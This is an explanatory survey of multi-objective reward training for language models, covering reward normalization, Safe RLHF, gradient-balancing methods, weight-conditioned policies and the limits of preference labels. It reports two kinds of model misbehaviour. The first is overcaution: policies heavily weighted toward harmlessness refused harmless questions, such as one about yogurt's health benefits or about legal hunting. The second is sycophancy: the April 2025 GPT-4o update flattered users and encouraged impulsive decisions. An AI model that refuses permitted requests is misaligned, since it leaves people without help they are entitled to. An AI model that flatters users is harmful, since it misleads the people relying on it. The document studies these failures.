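GRPO gives A, B and C the same advantage because they have the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that normalizing after adding always loses the differences between responses with equal totals. Normalizing each reward separately before adding favors A because correctness was the rarer success.

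Liu and colleagues' method doesn't preserve every distinction between responses, however. In one of their examples, two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. With equal weights, the two normalized rewards cancel exactly and all three responses get an advantage of zero, as they do under GRPO, although Liu and colleagues say their method would produce nonzero advantages.

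Correlations between rewards also affect the size of GRPO's updates. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, a total one point above average gives an advantage of 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, 0.51 when their correlation is 0.9, and 2.24 when it is −0.9. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that negatively correlated rewards can amplify noise in this way. *CorrGRPO* (2026) treats the adjustment for correlation as useful, but proposes a version in which rewards on small scales count as much as those on large ones.

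The measured gains from separate normalization are modest. On a tool-use test, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct formatting.

Normalization can also give a reward too much influence. If four responses differ by only 0.01 in politeness, dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences as large as the differences in correctness. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) points out that normalizing each component separately erases the components' relative scale, so it divides them all by one common number instead. Ichihara and colleagues found that fixed scales,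 estimated before training, also prevented the readability problem. Fixed scales would let a developer correct the units once without magnifying trivial differences in every group, but the right scales vary between kinds of text.

### Objectives that are easier to raise

Even when rewards are on the same scale, a policy may improve mainly on whichever objective is easiest. Song describes this as a general drawback of combining objectives into one reward. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to meet the limit within about 100 steps, but its accuracy fell at first.

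Reducing the weight on length helped little. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult math competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit.

GRPO's arithmetic may be part of the reason. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. Unless the developer discards such groups, a weight of 0.25 has the same effect there as a weight of 1. GDPO avoids this cancellation within a group by applying the weights after normalizing each reward. However, its results were also insensitive to the weights, probably because a model can shorten almost any answer but can't always make it correct.

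A more effective remedy was to award the point for length only when the answer was also correct. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both get 1 point. Under the conditional reward, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct one gets 1 and a short correct one gets 2. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
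|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Changing the reward improved accuracy about as much as changing the normalization, and only the combination beat the original model. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points and the differences are uncertain.

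It can be hard to predict which objective will be easy to learn. In a tool-use experiment in *SAW* (2026), correctness leveled off early while formatting kept changing. *SAW* proposes adjusting the reward weights during training.

### Weights that suit one prompt but not another

Suppose a short answer scores 0.5 for completeness and 1 for brevity, and a long answer scores the reverse. Someone asking when a train leaves wants the short one, and someone asking how to appeal an eviction wants the long one. If the scores are the same for both questions, adding them with fixed weights must favor the same kind of answer for both.

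*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts scores for 19 attributes and uses a small network to set their weights based on the prompt. Safety should get more weight for a prompt that could easily lead to a dangerous answer than for a math problem. Most attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers also subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each one to remove the correlation. Like other length corrections, this could remove differences that reflect real quality.

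ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model whose language model it was built on. It was more accurate on reasoning (97.3%, up from 86.4%) but slightly less accurate on easy chat comparisons. ArmoRM also learned from attribute ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the reward weights.

Developers can inspect ArmoRM's weights but don't choose them. The network learns them from ordinary comparison labels, so they estimate how much each objective counted in the annotators' judgments, which the annotators never recorded. The weights also depend only on the prompt, so two people who type the same question get the same weights even if they want different answers. They would need weights that each of them could adjust.

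### A compromise that no weights select

Some responses can't win under any weights. Suppose a writer asks for comments on a story, and the developer scores three possible responses from 0 to 1 for candor and kindness:

| Response | Candor | Kindness | Total with weight w on candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only criticism | 1 | 0 | w |
| Only praise | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Some of each | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

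Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced response never has the highest total. Without a KL penalty, the policy gives only criticism when w is 0.51 and only praise when it is 0.49. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) lists sensitivity to the weights among the main problems with this approach. A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual, but the combined reward still disfavors the balanced response. If the reference model gives each response a third of the time and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the balanced response at most 23% of the time.

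A policy that picks criticism or praise at random with equal probability averages 0.5 for both candor and kindness, while the compromise scores 0.45 for both. By these averages, the compromise is correctly ranked lower under a weighted sum, but the random policy gives every writer either the critical extreme or the praising one.

If a policy can mix responses freely, every point on the Pareto front of average scores is optimal for some set of weights. This qualifies the common criticism, which Li and colleagues repeat, that weighted sums have trouble reaching balanced trade-offs. However, the average scores may be balanced even if no single response that a user sees is.

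The writer loses nothing from this if a point of kindness fully makes up for a missing point of candor. If the writer needs some of both, it is better to judge each response by its lower score. The three responses then score 0, 0 and 0.45, so the balanced one ranks first. This rule has to be applied to each response to rule out the extremes, because applying it to the policy's averages would still favor the coin flip, with 0.5.

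### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem of competing rewards in a product with 500 million weekly users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

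OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of how combining rewards can go wrong, describing an update that made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably made the shift worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

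Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Under the GRPO formula, a single reward has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. Adding an uncorrelated reward with the same standard deviation lowers this to 0.71, and adding one with twice the standard deviation lowers it to 0.45. OpenAI doesn't give the weights or scales of its rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Normalizing each reward separately would not have been enough to prevent it, because with equal weights the thumbs ratings would have had as much influence as the primary signal.

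OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials use thumbs ratings as one of their measures, so they partly repeated the signal that training had just rewarded.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

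The incident is weaker evidence about any single reward than Meta's experiment with hearts, which compared different weights on live traffic. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change. But the incident shows that a combination can fail even when each part has passed its own test.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could reduce flattery that people later regret, but it could also reward a chatbot for changing what satisfies them. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert testers' impressions more weight and let some users try new models early. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable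 personality, even if user trials look good. In a weighted sum, enough approval from users can make up for any amount of flattery. The new rule removes that trade-off when OpenAI decides whether to release a model, but not during training.

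## Setting limits and choosing among trade-offs

Developers can also apply a limit like the one in OpenAI's new release rule during training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm of its responses below a set level.

### A limit on harm

Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Their agreement rate was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for harmlessness, compared with 62% when the researchers asked for a single overall preference.

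The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, r. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, c, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so rankings alone can't show which cost is too high. The safe and unsafe labels solve this by adding another loss for each response:

−log σ(s · c(y)),

where s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. A cost of 0 then corresponds to a 50% chance that the response is unsafe, a cost of 2 to 88% and a cost of −3 to 5%.

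Ideally, every response would cost less than zero. Since nobody can check every possible text, Dai and colleagues limit the average:

maximize average r(y), subject to average c(y) ≤ τ,

where the developer chooses τ. To enforce the limit, they subtract a penalty from the average reward:

average r(y) − λ · (average c(y) − τ).

Training adjusts the policy to make this expression large and the multiplier λ, which can't be negative, to make it small. While the average cost is above the limit, λ grows, and the policy gains more by reducing harm. Once the cost is below the limit, λ shrinks, and helpfulness counts for more. The update is

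new log λ = log λ + α · λ · (average c(y) − τ),

where α sets the step size. In their third round of training, the researchers used τ = −3, α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 1. Suppose that the average cost is 2 at the first update and −4 at the second:

| Update | Average cost | Cost minus limit | Change in log λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 2 | −4 | −1 | 0.04 × 1.22 × (−1) = −0.05 | 1.16 |

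Harm's share of the total weight, λ/(1 + λ), rises from 50% to 55% and then falls to 54%.

At any moment, then, the policy is still training on a weighted sum. With a KL penalty, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for some fixed λ. But setting a limit lets the developer choose an acceptable level of harm without knowing which weight will produce it. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the adjustable one when GPT-4 judged the results. This may be because the right fixed weight lies between the ones they tried, or because changing the weight during training helps.

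The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with little safety training. Human annotators labeled 53% of its responses harmful before the training and 2.5% after three rounds. People also rated the final model as more helpful, by an Elo margin that implies it would win 89% of comparisons with the original. These human judgments are better evidence than scores from the reward and cost models used in training.

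A limit on average cost can still permit a lot of harm. If four-fifths of responses have a cost of −6 and the rest have a cost of 9, the average is −3. Li and colleagues saw little improvement when they applied Safe RLHF to their Mistral model. The model's average cost was already −1.8, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the cost model classed 31% of its responses as harmful before training and 32% after.

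Later methods change the limit itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a high-confidence one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. But a guarantee about a cost model's scores is only as reliable as the cost model, and the one in the third round of Safe RLHF classified 86% of responses correctly.

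### Updates that hurt no objective

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a step improves it fastest. If the gradients conflict, a step along their weighted average can improve one objective and harm another.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Unless its length is zero, a small enough step in its direction improves every objective. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness:

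| Method | Direction | Rate of change in helpfulness | Rate of change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.5, 1) | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GAPO | (0.13, 0.47) | 1.0 | 0.34 |

MGDA improves both objectives at the same rate, which can hold back one with more room for improvement. Li and colleagues propose gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO), which first divides each gradient by its length or the square of its length. Objectives with longer gradients then improve faster, and none gets worse. To save memory, the researchers calculate the directions using only the model's last layer.

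A variant of GAPO adds the normalized gradients in proportion to the user's weights, which removes the protection. In the example above, putting 80% of the weight on helpfulness would make harmlessness worse.

Li and colleagues trained the Mistral model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The results on its test prompts are:

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
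|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.3 | 1.8 | 69% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.0 | 1.8 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.3 | 5.9 | 80% |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.5 | 7.9 | 84% |
| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.7 | 6.8 | 82% |

The models that produced these scores also supplied the rewards for training, so the table mainly shows how well each method raises the rewards it was given. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful ones. Its ratings confirmed that the first version of GAPO beat Safe RLHF. They also put that version well above the second, although the two had almost identical average scores on another dataset, HH-RLHF.

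### What a Pareto-stationary point guarantees

MGDA and GAPO stop when they reach a Pareto-stationary point. At such a point, some set of weights satisfies

w₁ · gradient₁ + w₂ · gradient₂ + … = 0,

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. This guarantees that no direction improves every objective at once, at least to a first approximation. Every point on the Pareto front has this property, but so do other points. A very different set of parameters might be better on every objective.

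The guarantee doesn't imply a balanced result either. A policy that has fully converged on helpfulness alone satisfies the condition with all the weight on helpfulness, however harmful it is. Ordinary training on a weighted sum also reaches a Pareto-stationary point if it converges, so these methods need experiments to show that they reach better points.

Calculating a full gradient for each objective takes a lot of computation in a model with billions of parameters, so He and Maghsudi propose PAMA, which takes less. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and derives the weights from the resulting values with a simple formula. For a single response, this amounts to using the smallest of those values. If a response has an advantage of 2 for harmlessness and 0.5 for length, the update uses 0.5. If the advantages are 2 and −0.3, there is no update.

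He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but the proof applies to the clipped objectives. A response below average on every objective causes no update, even though making it less likely would improve them all. In tests on models from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, PAMA reached higher rewards than a weighted sum and an approximate version of MGDA. The main results plot the same rewards used in training. One reward in each experiment was for response length alone, which a model can increase by padding.

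Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply gradient methods to DPO, with separate comparison labels and a separate DPO loss for each objective. Their method, RACO, starts with the user's weighted gradient and adds a limited correction toward the objective that would otherwise improve least. It also clips the correction, so an objective that the user weighted at 20% can't have a coefficient above 20% in the correction. Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is stationary for the user's weighted loss.

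In one experiment, the objectives were summary quality and brevity, which favored opposite responses in 60% of pairs. With 80% of the weight on quality, only RACO improved both objectives for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In a safety experiment on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those from two earlier methods. RACO's win rate ranged from 43% to 79% and was below 50% in six of 24 comparisons. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, where results within about 11 points of 50% could be due to chance.

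### Leaving the choice until use

A developer could also prepare for many trade-offs and choose one later. The simplest way is to train a separate policy for each set of weights, but this takes a lot of compute. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes training one policy per objective and averaging their parameters. For a weight of 80% on helpfulness, each parameter is 0.8 times its value in the helpfulness model plus 0.2 times its value in the harmlessness model. This works only if the models have the same architecture and starting point, and the averaged model gets no training of its own. In Li and colleagues' experiment, both the weighted sum and their own method gave better trade-offs than averaging parameters did.

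Other methods combine models during text generation. Multi-objective decoding mixes the models' probabilities for each next token, so every model has to run at every step. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during decoding.

A single policy can also learn to follow stated weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each prompt and reward the response according to those weights. Earlier methods of this kind drew the training weights from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues found that training on mostly even weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humor and helpfulness, where more extreme weights worked better.

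Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training:

max over policies, min over weight distributions, of the average weighted reward.

At each step, the algorithm samples weights, scores the policy's responses and shifts the distribution toward weights with low scores. It then trains the policy on weights from the new distribution. However, some weights may score low because the objectives conflict, and extra training on them would then achieve little.

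### Measuring a whole front

Researchers usually compare sets of trade-offs by their hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area between a policy's results and a reference point that is worse than all of them. Suppose the reference point is (0, 0) and three settings of a policy score (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1). Each result forms a rectangle with the reference point, and together these cover an area of 11. Without the middle setting, the area falls to 7, so including a good compromise increases the hypervolume.

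Percentage differences in hypervolume depend on the reference point. If we move it to (−1, −1), the two areas become 20 and 16, and losing the middle setting reduces the area by 20% instead of 36%. Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether the policy obeys the user, because the three settings cover the same area even if asking for more helpfulness produces less of it.

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on conversations from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and on Reddit summaries. They averaged hypervolume over five runs:

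| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humor and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness | GPU hours, first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups, merging models trained on mixed objectives | 9.5 | 7.0 | 1.47 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context, stating target scores in the prompt | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.32 | 20.1 |
| Panacea, building the weights into the model's layers | 7.7 | 4.5 | 0.79 | 20.4 |
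| MAESTRO | 10.6 | 8.9 | 1.48 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO beats the next best method by 12% and 27% on the conversations. On summaries, the difference is well within the variation between runs, perhaps because the two reward models rarely conflict there. Training 11 separate policies took 102 GPU hours.

The reward models used for these scores also trained the policies, so Lee and colleagues scored the responses again with different ones. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse, which suggests it had learned the quirks of its own reward models. The new scores also exposed that, for every method on HH-RLHF, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had most of the weight. The original reward model scored these refusals highly, while the new one penalized them.

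The reward model therefore determines what a stated weight means. When a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun, MAESTRO at 100% helpfulness listed some. At 50% it also advised checking local laws and getting a license, and at 100% harmlessness it refused to answer. Most people would probably consider the 50% answer at least as harmless as the refusal.

### Groups of people as objectives

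The objectives can also be the preferences of different groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the policy to maximize

(lowest average reward of any group) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

If the groups are unknown, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During policy training, each update aims to increase the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

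Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups. A single reward model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time when the other group was ten times as large. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's standards, preferred the trained model to the original for three pairs of groups. Group A is the larger one in the last column.

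| Pair | MaxMin, groups A and B | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The middle column seems to be the fairer comparison, because the users in the MaxMin experiment were evenly split. MaxMin's gains over it are mostly between 1 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

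One objection is that a small group can decide the outcome, because the formula doesn't include group size. Suppose 95% of people rate one response 10 and another 4, while the remaining 5% rate them 2 and 3. Without a KL penalty, MaxMin always chooses the second response, so the large group loses six points and the small group gains one. A few annotators who disliked everything could have the same power if the method put them in their own group.

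Comparison labels also don't show which group is worst off. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant was worth −1 to wealthier students and +20 to low-income students. If we score the answer without the grant as 0 for both groups, MaxMin leaves the grant out, because mentioning it would put the wealthier students below zero. If we instead subtract 20 from both of the low-income students' scores, MaxMin mentions the grant 95% of the time. Both sets of scores predict the same choices, so the developer would have to decide how well off each group is to begin with, using information that isn't in the labels.

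### Who sets the limit or the weights

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the limit in Safe RLHF as a "predefined safety threshold". Dai and colleagues set this threshold themselves and lowered it from 0 to −3 after the first round. They also shaped the cost model's definition of harm by accepting only annotators who matched the research team's answers at least 90% of the time. Only 70 of about 200 candidates qualified.

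*Rewarded soups* presents merging as a way to make alignment more transparent and reduce the cultural dominance of a few individuals. Policies that follow stated weights could also give users more control, but the developer still chooses the objectives, the reward models and the range of weights available. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer chooses the number of groups, which affects who can be the worst off.

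Some of these choices shouldn't be left to each user. If someone sets harmlessness to 0% and asks how to make a bomb, other people bear most of the risk. A developer could set a firm limit on that kind of harm and let each user adjust qualities such as humor or brevity, which mainly affect that user.

The limit affects people who may never use the chatbot, and a cost of −3 would mean little to most of them. They could more easily judge the responses that different limits produce, such as the three answers about hunting. A developer could ask a panel of people to choose among such responses, then find the limit that best matches their choices, but someone would still have to decide who sits on the panel.

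## What comparison labels cannot tell apart, and which measurements help

Suppose that such a panel splits evenly, with 50 people choosing response A and 50 choosing response B. A Bradley-Terry model then gives the two responses equal scores. But the split could have at least five causes, and each calls for a different repair:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | The responses are equally good thank-you notes | Record a tie |
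| A difference that nobody noticed | A contains a subtle error | Give annotators more time, expertise or help |
| Two opposed groups | Half want a technical answer and half a plain one | Personalize, or choose a compromise openly |
| A change of mind midway | Everyone preferred A until June and B afterward | Rely on the later labels |
| Two objectives in balance | A is more candid and B is kinder | Label each quality separately and set the trade-off deliberately |

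Recording a tie is the wrong repair if response A contains an error that nobody noticed, because the tie trains the reward model to ignore the error.

### Close or hidden?

Xing describes the problem of missed differences with a simple model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β · (R(A) − R(B)).

Here R is the score that annotators would give a response after considering everything relevant. The attention β, which can't be negative, measures how much the difference in R affects their choice. The default η is a bias unrelated to that difference, such as a habit of picking the first response. If there is no default, an even split means that either the responses are equally good or attention is zero.

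Labels alone can't settle which, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let ℓ be the observed log-odds for a pair. Choose any scores and any attention levels, then set η = ℓ − β · (R(A) − R(B)) for each pair. Putting this η back into the model gives exactly ℓ, so every choice of scores fits the data perfectly. For example, if 60% of people choose A, the log-odds are 0.41, and all of these explanations fit:

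| Explanation | True difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but most people miss it | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B is better, but people default to A | −1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

More labels would measure the 60% more precisely without favoring any of the three.

The proof is easy because the model allows a separate default for every pair. Without defaults, the majority on each pair favors the better response whenever attention is above zero, and only the size of the difference is unknown. But a good fit doesn't rule out defaults. If annotators give every concise response the same bonus, Bradley-Terry scores can fit their choices exactly, with the bonus included in the scores.

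Low attention also makes labels less informative. Suppose the true difference is 1, there is no default, and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of picking the worse response. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 labels with an attention of 1, and at least 325 with an attention of 0.1. With zero attention, every label is a coin flip, so no number of labels is enough. A labeling system that selects pairs with nearly even splits could therefore use up its labels on comparisons that annotators can't judge.

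Xing bases the model on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine only what seems worth the effort, but does not derive it strictly from that theory. The evidence from Chatbot Arena is mixed. The misfit Xing found in its votes was largest for coding prompts, which may take more attention to judge. But limited attention should make votes between near-copies less decisive, and Bakshi and colleagues found them more decisive. They avoided the identification problem by tying decisiveness to facts they knew before looking at any votes, such as whether two models belong to the same family. This adds a few parameters instead of one for every pair.

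### Hidden groups

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a similar limit for mixed populations. Suppose each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and half of the population has exactly the opposite weights from the other half. If the log-odds for a pair are d in one half, they are −d in the other, and the pooled share is

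½ · σ(d) + ½ · σ(−d) = ½.

Every pair splits evenly, however strongly the groups disagree, so the labels look the same as those from a population with no preferences. This result assumes that each person compares only one pair and follows the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that prompts are assigned at random, so that the prompts people judge are unrelated to their preferences.

The remedy is to ask each person to pick the best of three responses. Suppose one group scores a formal response 2, a neutral one 0 and a casual one −2, and the other group does the reverse:

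| Population | Any two of the three | Formal chosen from three | Neutral | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about tone | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two opposed groups | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The neutral response does badly because it is nobody's favorite. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an econometrics theorem showing that such choices determine the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people and sufficiently varied responses.

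*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no method that minimizes an average loss can reliably estimate how much a score gap varies across users.

### Tastes that go together

People who like one response may also tend to like another. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) model this by drawing each person's scores for all the responses from a joint normal distribution. If the average scores are all equal, people split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations. More generally, they prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same split on every pair.

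Best-of-three choices again solve the problem, provided that the scores follow a bell curve. The number of choices required grows roughly with the square of the number of options. The guarantee also assumes that every possible order of any three options has at least some minimum probability. Halving that minimum multiplies the number of choices in the guarantee by about 17 million, so the guarantee is of little use for estimating how many a developer would need in practice.

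In one simulation with equal averages and strong correlations, the researchers predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. A model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time, while the same model trained on pairs did no better than chance. The gains on real data were small. On sushi rankings, the model trained on three-way choices was 68% accurate, against 66% for a model without correlations. On jokes and films, the two models' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

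Correlations can matter more when choosing a set of options. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the model without correlations picked tuna and fatty tuna. The model with correlations replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which appeals to different people. A chatbot that offers several drafts also has to choose a set.

Three-way choices can mislead if people judge three options differently from two. Bakshi and colleagues gave language-model judges three answers to choose from and found that a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. Much of this effect came from pooling different prompts, but two of the four judges showed a clear effect even within a prompt. A statistical model that attributes every such shift to differences between people could find groups of people that don't exist.

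### What each measurement adds

Three-way choices are one of several ways to collect more than a winner:

| Measurement | What it helps to separate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same person again | Lasting disagreement from noise | A second label |
| Allowing "about the same" | Real preferences from forced choices | Fewer labels with a winner |
| Recording who annotated | Opposed groups from noise | Several labels per person, and less privacy |
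| Best of three, or a full ranking | Groups and correlated tastes, even among anonymous people | At least half as much reading again |
| Response time | Strong preferences from weak ones | Very little |
| Stated reasons | Competing objectives from indifference | Time to write and interpret them |
| Random assignment | Real differences from the effects of order, prompts or poor information | Less natural conversations |

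Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what the first two can reveal. They assume that people with no preference flip a fair coin when forced to choose, and that a person's two answers are independent given that person's stable preferences. Three populations with the same even split then look like this:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Says "about the same" if allowed |
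|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two lasting camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeated comparisons identify the camps, and the extra option separates ties from noise. An uneven split can be just as ambiguous. If 70% of annotators choose A, as many as 60% of all annotators might have no preference, with half of them choosing A by chance.

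With the settings of their simulation, guaranteeing the right diagnosis for a single pair with 95% confidence would take about 36,300 ordinary labels, 9,100 repeated ones and 570 with the extra option. In the simulation itself, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each other kind were enough. But the simulated people met all the assumptions, and Saravanan and colleagues did not test real people. They suggest collecting repeated labels only on a small subset of the data.

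Repeating a question is misleading if people remember their first answer, which is why the kidney study disguised its repeated questions. Repeating a question also doesn't show whether a consistent choice reflects a value or a fixed mistake, because someone who trusts confident answers may choose the same wrong one twice. Letting annotators declare a tie has a similar weakness, since an annotator who misses an error will probably call the responses equal. Training can still use ties. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to include them.

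### Knowing who chose

If a developer knows which labels came from the same person, a few choices can reveal that person's group. Chidambaram and colleagues use an algorithm that alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each group and training a policy for each group on everyone's labels, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose two groups are equally large, and one chooses formal responses 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone who picks a formal response once has an 80% chance of belonging to the first group. After three formal choices in a row, the chance is 98%.

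They then combine the policies into one that minimizes the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how far the combined policy falls short of the best policy for that group. This avoids a problem with MaxMin-RLHF, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change its regret. In the Pell Grant example, leaving the grant out lowers the low-income students' score by 20 points, while mentioning it lowers the other students' score by 1, so the rule favors mentioning it. The developer still has to assume that a point means the same in both groups.

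*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that even a little information about annotators helps, but that learning the best single policy reliably requires full feedback from each type of user. Knowing which group annotators belong to also doesn't explain why the groups differ, since one group may know more than the other.

### What speed can reveal

Psychologists often describe a choice as a gradual accumulation of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, a running total moves randomly but drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the score gap v. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold, b for one option or −b for the other. The choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula with log-odds of 2bv, and the average time is

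(b/v) · tanh(bv),

or b² when v is zero. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

With b = 0.5, indifferent people take 0.25 units of time on average to decide, while two opposed camps with gaps of 4 and −4 take 0.12, even though both populations split evenly between the options. But indifferent people in a hurry, with b = 0.35, also average 0.12, so decision time measures preference strength only if people are equally careful.

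Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) make that assumption in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They prove that response times then reveal the population's average score gap, even if each anonymous person chooses only once. Their method gives fast choices more weight and estimates the threshold from the response times. In the Pell Grant example, the method could in principle detect that the minority cares much more than the majority.

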